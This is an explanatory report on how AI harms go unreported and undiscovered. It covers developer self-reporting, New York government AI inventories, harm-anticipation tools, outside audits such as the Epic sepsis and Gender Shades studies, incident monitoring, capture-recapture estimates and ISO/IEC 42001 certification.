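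The researchers scored what each source reported on seven topics, from bias to the working conditions of people who label data. A source got 0 if it had nothing on the topic and 1 for a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias. It got 2 for a concrete result without enough explanation of the method, and 3 if a reader could understand how the evaluators reached the result. First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party sources 2.64.

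These averages exaggerate the difference, because the researchers gathered the two groups in different ways. Every release report received a score on all seven topics, and about two-thirds of those 1,302 scores were zeros. The researchers found third-party sources by searching for each topic by name, so a source that turned up in a search for "privacy" would hardly ever score 0 on privacy. They also kept only peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards that rank models. Peer reviewers expect authors to explain their methods, and that explanation earns a 3.

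Release reports alone average about 0.56, based on the study's figures for each type of organisation. A fairer comparison leaves out the zeros and counts only the topics on which developers reported something, where the average was about 1.7. That is still well below the outsiders' 2.64, so they do give more detail, but the gap is about half as wide as it appears from the published averages.

Reuel and colleagues scored how detailed the reporting was and did not judge whether the tests were sound, so a developer or an academic could earn a 3 by carefully describing a poor test. They warn, for example, that bias tests with only two gender categories miss people who fit neither. The scores are fairly reliable, since two people who scored the same item independently agreed exactly 85% of the time.

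Self-reported assessments omit more on some topics than on others, and the amount of third-party work also varies by topic. In the table below, a third-party result is one source's finding on one topic for one model.

| Topic | Release reports with nothing on it | Third-party results |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
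| Unequal performance between groups | 65% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Privacy and data protection | 83% | 162 |
| Data-labelling and moderation work | 92% | 0 |

About half of outside evaluators' results concern sensitive content, and these evaluators mostly study popular models from the United States and China. A little-known model may have neither a useful report from its developer nor any outside test.

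Nobody outside the developer studied the labelling and moderation work, because outsiders can't observe it. Only the developer knows how many people it hired to label data, in which countries, and for which tasks. The same is largely true of where the training data came from, how much computing power the developer used, and what it cost. Outsiders can estimate a model's emissions, but the estimate depends on where the data centre gets its electricity, and one interviewee said that some computing providers won't reveal even a data centre's postcode. On these subjects, an independent audit can't replace self-reporting unless the auditor has access to the developer's records.

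Developers used to disclose more about environmental impact and bias. The average score for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the third quarter of 2025. Reuel and colleagues found a similar decline for bias. Meta, for instance, reported bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. But the trend for bias is less steady, and the average in the third quarter of 2025 was 1.09, the highest since early 2023. Each quarter has so few models that one or two thorough reports can change the average substantially.

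Some developers publish results long after release. OpenAI, for example, published fairness results for GPT-3.5 about a year and a half after it released the model. By then, companies had already built products on it.

### Government agencies that list their own tools

An agency can fail to report an entire AI tool, not just one of its risks, and outsiders then have no assessment to ask for. New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli, whose office audits public bodies, has examined this problem in both the state government and New York City.

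DiNapoli's April 2025 audit of the state covered the agencies for older people, prisons, motor vehicles and transport. They used AI for tasks such as monitoring prisoners' phone calls, according to Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025). *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025) reports that the state had no inventory of its AI systems and that its short policy left agencies to work out their own responsibilities. The state was about to compile an inventory from the agencies' own reports. The auditors predicted that it would be incomplete, partly because agencies had no training in identifying AI.

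The state published the inventory on 30 December 2025, and the prediction proved correct. New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026) found that only 13 of about 100 agencies had reported any AI, with 19 tools between them. The motor vehicles department listed software for checking documents and translating forms, but not the facial recognition it had used since 2010 to detect fraud. The State Police did not appear in the inventory, although contract records show that they use Dataminr, an AI threat-monitoring service that another state agency did list.

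These gaps don't prove that anyone hid anything, because the rules excluded internal tools and let agencies ask to withhold others for safety or privacy reasons. The state has not disclosed how many agencies asked. The definition of a reportable tool was also unclear. An agency that uses AI to decide which permit applications to read first could reasonably call that internal, although it affects the people waiting. The state's technology office, which compiled the inventory, warned that it had not independently validated the entries, and its director told legislators that the list was probably incomplete.

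New York Focus could find omitted tools only if they appeared in another source, such as a contract or a press release. Its examples show that the inventory is incomplete, but not how many tools are missing.

One tool on the list, the AI hiring platform Eightfold, is similar to the ranking example. The state's Labor Department uses it to match jobseekers with jobs, and Eightfold is being sued for allegedly screening applicants illegally. The department told New York Focus that it had completed a risk assessment to ensure Eightfold complied with state policy, but did not say whether it had taken extra precautions because of the lawsuit. In June 2026, the technology office dropped a rule that would have required some agencies, including the Labor Department, to carry out these assessments jointly with the office, and agencies now do them largely on their own.

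New York City has reported on its tools for longer. According to Route Fifty's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026), the law has required the city since 2020 to publish a yearly list of its agencies' algorithmic tools. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation (2026) reported record numbers of both tools and agencies in its latest list. This is some evidence that reporting improves with practice, although the numbers may also have risen because agencies use more AI.

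In 2023 the Comptroller's office examined New York City agencies, including the police and the child welfare service, and described the city's approach to AI governance as incomplete and ad hoc. A follow-up audit in August 2026 found that the city had only partly carried out each of the three recommendations from 2023, Smart Cities Dive reports. The city still had no complete inventory of AI tools and relied on agencies to report their own. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city's process for assessing risk was voluntary and unfinished. The city had also not finished its procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability is meant to evaluate agencies' tools and take complaints from the public. The city was due to create the office by June 2026, but by the end of August it had announced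 little beyond funding for six posts.

DiNapoli's audits examine how agencies govern AI, and they don't establish whether any particular tool treated people unfairly. They do show the value of having an outsider ask how an inventory was compiled. A reader of the state inventory sees only the 19 tools it lists, but the auditors had examined the guidance and training behind it and could tell in advance that it would have gaps.

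### Three causes of silence

An organisation may leave a harm out of its report because it doesn't know about the harm, hasn't measured it, or doesn't want to disclose it. Suppose three developers sell hiring tools that rank applicants lower for gaps in their work history. The first has never considered such gaps. The second suspects a problem but hasn't tested for it because it has no data on why applicants were out of work. The third has tested its tool and found that it ranks people lower if they took time off to care for a relative, but doesn't report the result. None of their model cards mentions the problem, so a customer who reads them can't tell which of the three reasons applies to which developer.

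Developers could remove some of the confusion by saying when they haven't tested for something. Reuel and colleagues had a scoring rule for such statements but found none.

The interviews give a better view of the reasons for silence. The researchers spoke to ten people in September and October 2025. Five worked for companies and the others for non-profits, universities and a civil society group. The researchers found them through their own contacts and those contacts' recommendations. Ten people recruited this way can describe these reasons but can't show how common each one is.

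Several people gave reasons for not measuring some AI risks. An academic said bias depends so much on context that there are no good tests for it. Someone who evaluates models at a company said new tests take a great deal of time to design, and a non-profit employee said there weren't enough researchers to do the work. These explanations are most convincing for privacy and labelling work, where there are few reliable methods.

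Others described a reluctance to disclose. One company employee said that bias is "something we downplay", given the political climate. Another said that companies don't report on the environment because they don't want to look bad. The figures support this account, because developers who published environmental results in 2022 and later stopped clearly knew how to produce them. They may have stopped measuring as well as publishing, but they must still have known that data centres affect the environment.

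These two causes can be hard to separate. The employee who spoke about downplaying bias also said that companies often run evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business figures or are required by regulators. A company that expects an embarrassing result can avoid hiding it by never running the test. Selbst similarly predicts that fear of liability will discourage companies from looking for harms.

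Ignorance is the hardest cause of omissions to study, because an interviewee can't describe a harm that nobody at her company has thought of. The seven topics that Reuel and colleagues chose are well known, so a large developer that reports nothing about privacy has almost certainly heard of privacy risks. Their study is good evidence that developers leave out harms they could have reported, but it contains very little about unknown harms. A clearer example of ignorance in the New York inventory is the state's criminal justice agency, which pays for local police technology but said that it doesn't track or evaluate the AI bought with its grants. The agency can't report harms from tools it doesn't know about, although it could find out about them by asking.

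Each cause calls for a different remedy. A legal duty to publish test results would help when developers withhold them, but it could also lead developers to test less, as BSA warned about compulsory publication of internal assessments. Shared testing methods and research funding would help developers who want to measure a harm but can't. Neither remedy does much about harms a developer has never considered. To notice those, the developer needs an outside prompt, such as software that suggests possible harms or a complaint from someone the system turned down.

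## How harms nobody had listed are found

An organisation's own staff can find more of the harms missing from its assessment if something prompts them to think more widely. Outsiders can test the system again with different data or questions. Otherwise, the harm is discovered when something goes wrong in use.

### Helping insiders foresee more

To help people assess AI systems, several research teams have built software that suggests possible harms. One example, AHA! (Anticipating Harms of AI), starts with a table. Each row is a group the system could affect, such as job applicants, their families or the hiring manager. Each column is a way the system could go wrong, such as wrongly rejecting someone once or doing so repeatedly. The software turns every cell into a short story ending with "you may be harmed because", which a person or a language model then completes. In *AHA!*, Buçinca, Pham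 and colleagues (2023) gave stories about five hypothetical systems, including a hiring tool, to 98 crowdworkers and to GPT-3, an early language model. They judged only 7% of the 4,113 answers to be nonsense or not really a harm.

They then interviewed nine specialists in responsible AI, seven of them from one large technology company. Each specialist brainstormed harms unaided before looking at AHA!'s list. All nine pointed to plausible harms on the list that they thought they would have missed. One had forgotten the content moderators, whose job is stressful. But the interviews had no comparison group, so they can't show whether an ordinary checklist would have worked as well. Some specialists worried that teams would read through hundreds of suggestions instead of thinking up harms themselves.

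In *Farsight*, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared three aids for identifying the harms of an AI system. The Farsight tool works inside the software that developers use to write instructions for a language model. It shows them news about related AI failures and suggests uses, affected people and harms. Forty-two Google employees listed harms for an email summariser on their own, then assessed a second system with one of the aids, then listed harms for an article summariser on their own. For the second task, 14 people had Farsight, 14 had a simpler version of it, and 14 had a written guide that combined Microsoft's harm-modelling method with a published list of harm types.

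After using Farsight, people listed an average of 2.4 more harms on their own than before. Those who used the simpler version listed 3.0 more, and those who used the guide listed slightly fewer. Of the 42 participants, 28 tried both the guide and one of the tools, and they recorded about four more harms with the tool than with the guide. Some of the additional harms were the tool's own suggestions that participants kept.

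Seven raters, four of whom had worked on the paper, judged the extra harms to be no more likely or severe on average. The raters barely agreed with one another, so they could easily have missed a real difference. At first, most participants looked for harms by starting with technical failures, but afterwards more of them asked who would use the system, who else it would affect and how someone might misuse it. This change may matter more than the number of harms, because developers rarely mention misuse in their model cards.

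*RiskRAG* (2025), another paper led by Pooja Rao, tests a tool that collects risk descriptions from the model cards of similar models and from the AI Incident Database. A language model then rewrites them to fit the model in question. In the main experiment, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two AI models for a task and explained their choice, once with the models' original risk sections and once with RiskRAG's reports. Developers and designers named significantly more risks with RiskRAG, but media professionals did not.

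People who read a longer list of risks will tend to mention more of them, so the experiment partly measures what participants had just read. RiskRAG also relies on what other developers and journalists have already written, so it can help a developer find harms she didn't know about, but probably not harms that nobody has identified yet.

Newer experiments have had mixed results. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, ran ten workshops with 54 people. For a chatbot companion, three teams with an AI assistant listed 96 risks and three without one listed 80. For a system that allocates kidneys for transplant, two teams with the assistant listed 46 risks and two without listed 42. Outside raters found the AI-assisted chatbot risks more plausible and more severe, but no more original. The researchers also noticed that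 people's own ideas were more often about society and the long term, while the AI mostly suggested limitations of the model. With so few teams, one talkative group could account for much of the difference.

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) matches new products with 2,034 past incidents. The researchers tested the software on products from the twenty months after the period that supplied its training data. A language model compared the incidents RiskLens suggested with those from a generic system, and preferred RiskLens's 85% of the time. Nobody checked what later went wrong with the products, so the test did not measure foresight. The 21 people who tried the software pointed out things it ignored, including which vulnerable groups a product might affect. The researchers then added 13 features to the comparison.

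All five projects measured how many harms people listed or how good the suggestions seemed to a judge. None measured harms that later occurred, and several could not have, because the researchers had invented the systems. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) has the same limitation. Teams in a classroom filled in one of three assessment forms for a hypothetical video chatbot, one version of which interviewed job candidates.

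A better test would use AI products that have been on the market for several years. One team would assess them with a suggestion tool and another without, both using only documents from before each product's release. The researchers would then count how many of the harms reported since release each team had listed. Running this test fairly would be hard now, because the language model behind the tool was probably trained on news about those products.

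Current models are far more capable than GPT-3 and would probably suggest more harms, but a longer list takes more of the assessor's time. One Farsight participant warned that people have "an empathy quota", and that worrying about harms they can't prevent might displace more useful work.

### Testing by outsiders

Outsiders have found serious problems in AI systems that companies were already selling. One such system is a model from Epic, an American company whose software many hospitals use for patient records. The model warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on the records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. They published the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021).

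The study's main measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong's team measured 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays.

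The study covers a single hospital system, and part of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis. But the result mattered to patients in Michigan because it measured how well the model worked on them. Missed cases of sepsis were already a known risk, and Wong's team found how often they happened by checking a claim the developer had made. Epic released a revised model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it, according to the health news site STAT.

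Gender Shades, the 2018 audit that exposed the gap in NIST's face recognition tests, went beyond checking the developers' claims. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Each product misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women, a difference that a single accuracy figure for all faces would have hidden.

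Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test a year later in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2018 audit | 2019 follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

The usual interpretation, that publicity pushed the three named companies to improve, is plausible. But there are no earlier figures for Kairos and Amazon, so the follow-up can't show that these two had improved less. It also used the same photographs as the first audit, and the named companies may have prepared for them.

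In 2019, NIST began to report differences in face recognition error rates between demographic groups. IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw features that guess a person's gender or age. Comparing error rates by skin colour and gender is now a standard check, so an auditor who works from a list will find this harm.

Outsiders also notice different harms because they answer to different people. Raji and colleagues give the example of companies that make policing software, which put the needs of police officers first because the police are their customers. The people who live in the area may have different expectations. Internal auditors may also favour problems that are easy to measure. Critics have accused Twitter, Facebook and HireVue of concentrating on fairness at the expense of harder questions, such as privacy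 and whether the product works at all.

The Epic and Gender Shades studies became famous because they found serious harms. They are good evidence that outsiders can discover such harms, but they don't show how often a typical outside test does.

### Searching everyday decisions for bias

*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined an automated search with the opinions of ordinary people to audit AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks for a user. The audit began with a list of everyday activities from a US survey of how people spend their time. For each activity, GPT-5.4 wrote a scenario with two reasonable options. It then played 20 characters from each of several groups, which differed by race, gender identity or political views, and chose an option for each character.

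The researchers tried 804 combinations of an activity and one of these three characteristics, and found 506 cases in which the groups chose differently. Given a choice between a formal channel, such as a booking website, and an informal one, such as a text message, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal one 40% of the time, compared with 57% for White, Black and Asian characters. An agent that assumed from a real user's race that she preferred informal channels could leave her with fewer records if she later wanted a refund or had to complain.

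Software found these cases, and the crowd only helped to rank them. The researchers showed 500 people pairs of cases, drawn from 306 of the 506, and asked which of the two deserved a review more. People who judged the same pair agreed only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Some dismissed a case because it matched a stereotype they believed. For example, one participant thought a child-care scenario was realistic because men are usually less involved with children. Even a large crowd may therefore fail to notice harms that experts miss.

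The search could also produce false alarms. If a scenario showed no significant difference, the software could rewrite it up to three times. With four attempts at the usual 5% significance level, a combination with no real bias would have up to a 19% chance of showing a significant difference. But when the researchers ran the 306 cases on two other models, the groups came out in the same order more than 90% of the time, so most of the patterns are probably real. The patterns come from models told which group to imitate, and real agents may behave differently.

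The method is still promising because it starts from a list of things people do rather than a list of suspected harms. It can find bias where nobody had thought to look, such as in a fishing tournament. But Alexander and colleagues chose the groups in advance, and none was defined by gaps in work history, so their search could not have found bias against people with such gaps.

### Harms that appear after release

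Some harms can't be observed until people are using an AI system, even if someone predicted them. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents and of what companies disclose, groups harms by whether they arise from the system's capabilities, from people's interaction with it, or across society. Tests before release are best at finding problems with capabilities.

Dependence on a chatbot develops over weeks or months of interaction, so a tester won't experience it in an afternoon. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) collects 1,331 reported incidents involving children, and its categories include manipulation and dependency, and the worsening of self-harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) suggests studying effects such as those on mental health by combining field tests with data on how people use a system.

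Other harms appear only when many organisations use the same AI system. If one employer's ranking tool marks people down for a gap in their work history, they can apply elsewhere, but if most employers in a region license the same tool, they may be turned down everywhere. No employer would see this in its own records, where each case looks like an ordinary rejection.

Testing also tends to miss rare harms. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000. A developer that tests 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing this once. If the public has a million conversations a day with the chatbot, it will give such advice about ten times a day.

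A system's effects can also change after release. The vendor may update the model, or different people may start applying for the jobs. Recruiters who at first read every application may come to trust the ranking and read only the top ten. An assessment made before release would then no longer describe how the system is used.

Complaints reveal a harm quickly if the people affected know that something has happened to them and can compare notes. In August 2020, after the pandemic forced the UK government to cancel A-level exams, it used an algorithm to set the grades, which largely decide university places. As Buçinca and colleagues recount, 40% of students got lower grades than expected, and poorer students were hit harder. Thousands of students protested, and the government withdrew the grades. Every student had received a result, knew that an algorithm had produced it and could compare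 it with the grade they expected.

A rejected job applicant usually has none of these advantages, and if she complains, her case on its own looks like bad luck. Someone has to collect complaints from many applicants and record details such as career breaks before anyone can see a pattern.

Incident databases collect some of these harms, mostly from news reports, but their contents differ a good deal. Of the 1,331 incidents in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, 1,143 came from the OECD's incident monitor and only 47 from the AI Incident Database. An organisation that checks a single database will probably miss many incidents.

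The way analysts search a database can also limit what they find. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) uses a language model to decide whether each incident matches a particular harm, such as injuries from self-driving vehicles. The model agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with one another. The method helps track whether a known harm is becoming more common, but somebody still has to read the incidents that don't fit any category to discover a new one.

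Monitoring usually finds a harm only after someone has suffered it, so the benefit goes mainly to later users, and to other organisations if they hear about the harm. RiskRAG and RiskLens are meant to pass this information on by showing past incidents to people assessing new systems.

### Estimating how many harms are still missing

If two groups draw up separate lists of harms, the overlap gives a rough idea of how many harms neither group has found. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology. A biologist catches some fish from a lake, marks them and puts them back, then catches a second batch. If half of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of the fish in the lake.

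Suppose insiders list 20 harms from the applicant-ranking tool and outsiders list 15, with 10 on both lists. The insiders found two-thirds of the outsiders' harms. If they also found two-thirds of all the harms that exist, the total is 20 ÷ (2/3) = 30. Together, the two groups found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different harms, so there are about five that neither group has listed.

This only works if each group is no more likely to find the harms the other found than the harms the other missed. In practice, both groups will list the obvious harms, such as bias against women, and tend to miss the obscure ones. That makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Suppose there are another 15 harms that neither group could have thought of, perhaps because nobody in either group had ever applied for a job after years of caring for a relative. The true total would be 45, but the two lists would not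 change, so the estimate would still be 30.

The estimate can also be too high. If the insiders concentrate on the software and the outsiders on its social effects, they might have only five harms in common, and the formula would give 60. The estimate also depends a lot on what counts as the same harm. If one list has "bias against women" and the other has "lower ranking after maternity leave", somebody has to decide whether they match.

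Software engineers have used capture-recapture to estimate how many defects remain after several people have inspected a program or its design. Lionel Briand and colleagues tested the method on data from real inspections in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2000). With too few inspectors, none of the versions they tried was accurate enough, and the estimates could be much too low. The calculation needs at least two lists of AI harms, and an estimate based on only two is likely to have the same problem.

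The AHA! experiment shows how misleading this estimate can be. For the hiring tool, crowdworkers produced an average of 11.1 types of harm per affected group and GPT-3 produced 10.9. Together they produced 13.6, which implies an overlap of 8.4. The formula gives a total of about 14.4 (11.1 × 10.9 ÷ 8.4), as if the two sources had found nearly every type of harm.

That is hard to believe, because the crowdworkers and GPT-3 were completing the same stories, all of which were about the system making mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't cover deliberate misuse, or harms from a system that works as intended, so both sources shared these blind spots. The types of harm were also broad, so "opportunity loss" would count as found even if nobody had thought of applicants with gaps in their work history.

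A capture-recapture estimate is more useful as a warning than as reassurance. When two groups' lists of harms have little in common, there are probably many more harms to find, but nearly identical lists may only mean that the groups think alike.

### Discovery and disclosure

Requiring companies to publish what they know would not have been enough to uncover these problems. Epic had given hospitals an accuracy figure for its model, but a team needed access to patients' records to show that the model did much worse in Michigan. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies behind the face analysis products knew about the errors. Microsoft and Megvii cut their error rates to a few per cent within about a year, so they could presumably have measured the problem earlier.

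The evidence for outside testing is stronger than the evidence for suggestion tools, because outside tests have uncovered failures in products already in use, while experiments with suggestion tools show only that people write longer lists. Still, the tools are cheap, and an assessor who checks their suggestions risks little by using them. An employer that wants to find harms missing from its assessment would do better to give outsiders the data to test its ranking tool and give rejected applicants a way to complain. It should also record those complaints, because fifty from applicants with career gaps might show a pattern that a single complaint could not.

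## How certification works and what auditors and expert advisers do in it

An employer that can't test a ranking tool itself may ask the vendor for a certificate. Certifiers issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, such as the one Schellman issued to Workday, through a procedure that companies have long used for quality and information security. The certifier starts with what the company has written about itself, including its own risk and impact assessments, and then checks whether the company does what those documents describe.

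ISO/IEC 42001 sets the requirements for the company, while separate standards cover certifiers. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to anyone who certifies a management system, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for those who certify AI management systems. India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB) assesses certifiers with a checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), which includes clauses from ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006.

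### From application to certificate

If the developer of the ranking tool wants a certificate, it must first build a management system. The contents list in Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001* includes an AI policy, a risk assessment, an impact assessment and an internal audit. The developer does all of this itself. It must carry out the assessments and document the results, but it can decide what to monitor and measure, according to IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*.

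Before the auditors arrive, the developer should have a file of policies, assessments, staff competence records and event logs, according to Standards Australia's *Spotlight on*. The file also contains a statement of applicability, in which the developer lists the safeguards it has adopted and explains why it left others out.

In its application, the developer proposes what the certificate should cover and says whether a consultant helped. The developer could try to leave out the ranking tool and certify only the part of the business that makes a scheduling assistant, but the certifier has to make sure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system.

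The certifier also asks whether the developer will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier thinks it needs that material for a proper audit, it must wait until the developer provides access. Otherwise, it may go ahead and issue a certificate without seeing the code.

The audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors mainly review documents to learn how the management system is designed and whether the developer is ready for a full audit. They report any concerns, and the developer gets time to deal with them.

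At stage 2, the auditors check whether the developer "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures", as ISO/IEC 42006 puts it. They interview staff, watch them work and read records, usually at the developer's offices, though they may do some of this remotely. They look at only a sample. If the developer has written 12 impact assessments, one of them badly flawed, and the auditors read three at random, they have a 75% chance of missing the flawed one. A good auditor would improve the odds by choosing the assessments of the riskiest systems. The auditors must tell the developer at the closing meeting that their evidence came from a sample, and must repeat this in their report.

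If the developer has broken a requirement, the auditors record a nonconformity, which must name the requirement and give the evidence. For example, the developer's procedure might call for a lawyer to approve every impact assessment, and one of the three might lack that approval. The auditors may not suggest the cause or the solution, since they would later be checking their own advice. The developer has to work out what went wrong and correct it. If the nonconformity is major, meaning it casts doubt on whether the management system can work as intended, the certifier must verify the correction before it grants the certificate. For a minor one, an acceptable plan to correct it is enough. If the certifier can't verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months, it has to repeat stage 2.

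The auditors then recommend whether to grant the certificate, but people who took no part in the audit make the decision. This protects against an auditor who has become too friendly with the client. It is less protection against problems the auditors missed, because the decision-makers work mainly from the auditors' report.

### Keeping the certificate

The certificate normally runs for three years. The certifier returns for a surveillance audit in each of the first two years and audits the whole management system again before the certificate expires. A surveillance audit is smaller than the original audit and covers, among other things, earlier nonconformities, complaints, internal audits and changes at the company.

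After a surveillance audit, the certifier can keep the certificate in force based only on the lead auditor's conclusion, unless there is a major nonconformity or another reason to consider suspension. Independent decision-makers are therefore sure to be involved only when the certifier grants or renews the certificate.

Certifiers can also visit at short notice to investigate a complaint. They must suspend the certificate of a company that persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or that won't allow audits on schedule. Most suspensions last no more than six months. If the company still hasn't fixed the problem, the certifier withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope.

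Audits are a year apart, which is a long time in AI. Between them, the developer must promptly tell the certifier about anything that could stop its management system from meeting the standard, but it may not have to report a new model that it builds under its existing procedures. So an employer could be using a ranking model that didn't exist when the auditors last visited.

Anyone can ask the certifier whether a certificate is valid and what it covers, but the audit report is confidential unless the client agrees to release it. An employer that can't see its vendor's report would learn more from Canada's published questionnaires, which show every answer.

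### How accreditation checks the certifier

An accreditation body examines certifiers much as certifiers examine companies. On the NABCB checklist, the certifier enters which of its own documents meets each requirement. NABCB's assessors then mark "yes" or "no" and add comments. Accreditors can also observe a certifier's auditors at work on a client's premises.

Many of the clauses are about the certifier as a business. It must have insurance or a similar arrangement, show that financial pressure doesn't affect its judgement, handle complaints and appeals, and audit itself, normally once a year. It may not outsource ISO/IEC 42001 audits to another firm.

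ISO/IEC 42006 also sets minimum qualifications for auditors. An auditor must have a university-level education, at least four years of full-time experience in IT or data protection, and at least one year of AI-related work. An auditor also needs 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience auditing management systems. An audit team must collectively understand subjects such as impact assessment, data quality and bias.

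Lead auditors should have taken part in at least three audits under ISO/IEC 42001, but few people had done so when ISO/IEC 42006 appeared. During a transition period that runs into 2027, three information-security audits count instead. The lead auditor of a hiring tool may therefore have learned the job by checking how companies protect their data. That experience is useful for examining records and access controls, but it teaches little about how employers treat job applicants.

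NABCB's checklist also requires audit teams to be able to trace signs of serious incidents back to the part of the management system that failed. No clause requires the certifier to count the harms caused by its certified companies' AI systems. An accredited certifier has shown that it follows certification rules, but not that certification makes AI safer.

### Auditors, technical experts and consultants

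The lead auditor divides up the work, tries to settle disagreements with the client and is responsible for the report. If the team lacks specialist knowledge it needs, the certifier can add a technical expert, such as an occupational psychologist for the ranking tool.

The psychologist works under an auditor's direction and may not act as an auditor. The certifier and the client agree on her role in advance, and if she comes from outside, she must disclose any past relationship with the client. If she notices that the tool marks down applicants with gaps in their work history, she tells the auditor, who decides whether this breaks a requirement. This arrangement makes sense because auditors should judge a company against the published standard, not one specialist's opinions. But it also means that the person most likely to recognise an unknown harm has no say in the outcome.

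A consultant can help the developer build its management system but can't certify the result. Certifiers may not sell management-system consultancy at all, and ISO/IEC 42006 also forbids them to advise their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. They can't do a client's internal audits either, even if they call the work an "inspection" or an "assessment". They may teach public courses if the content is generic.

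Someone who has consulted for a company should normally wait two years before helping to certify it. European Accreditation's *Question 37.13 ISO 17021-1:2015, clause 9.1.3* concerns freelance auditors who also have jobs at certified organisations, often as quality or environmental managers. They know from the inside how management systems work, but they also have reasons to sympathise with the companies they audit. Even when auditors have no such jobs, the client still chooses and pays the certifier.

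In Canada, a federal department needs at least one peer reviewer if its automated system scores at Level II or above on the government's questionnaire. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive, the reviewer can come from another public body, a university or a non-governmental organisation, or can be a contractor with the right expertise. The department has to publish the review or a plain-language summary before it launches the system.

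The reviewer doesn't pass or fail the system or issue a certificate, and the directive doesn't require the department to take her advice. She resembles the technical expert on a certification audit in this respect, but her advice is at least partly public. If she warned that a hiring tool marked down people who had been carers, applicants and journalists who read the full published review could ask what the department did about it, though a summary might leave the warning out. The same warning from a technical expert would normally stay in the certifier's confidential files.

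Many official evaluators of general-purpose AI are in a similar position. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions and found that governments had given almost none of the evaluation bodies they set up the power to act on their findings.

### Certifying a management system, a product or a person

A vendor's website might mention a certified company, a certified tool and certified staff, which are three separate claims. Unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a product certificate covers the tool itself, and the body that issues it should follow a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065. Individuals can also earn certificates. PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Scheme*, for example, describes a "Lead Auditor" credential for people who want to show that they can audit an AI management system and lead a team.

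| What is certified | What the examiner looks at | What a buyer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Management system | Policies, procedures and a sample of records | Whether a particular tool treats people fairly |
| Product | The tool, against stated requirements | Whether the tool causes harms that the requirements don't cover |
| Person | Individual knowledge and experience | Whether that person did a given audit well |

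Certifiers have to guard against confusion between the first two. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certificate must say that it does not authorise the company to label its products, processes or services. The company can't put the certifier's mark on a product or suggest in its advertising that the certifier has approved a product. This rule is harder to enforce for software than for physical products, since a company may display the mark on its website next to the "buy" button without saying anything false.

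According to ISO (2025), a product certification scheme under ISO/IEC 17065 can use a management-system certificate to avoid repeating tests. Even with the certificate, someone still has to examine the product.

### A certified process that misses a harm

Suppose the ranking tool's developer has a thorough procedure for impact assessments. A product manager must complete one for every tool, consult two other departments, test for bias by sex and ethnicity, get a director's signature and repeat the assessment every year. The staff follow the procedure exactly. Their assessment covers unfair treatment of women, ethnic minorities and disabled people, and the tests show no large differences between the groups. It omits applicants with gaps in their work history, whom the tool ranks lower.

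At stage 1, the auditors find that the procedure is complete. At stage 2, their sample includes the ranking tool's assessment, and they find the consultation notes, the test results and the signature. To record a nonconformity, they would have to name a requirement the developer had broken, and none of the requirements mentions career gaps. The developer gets its certificate, and people who took time off to care for a relative still miss out on interviews.

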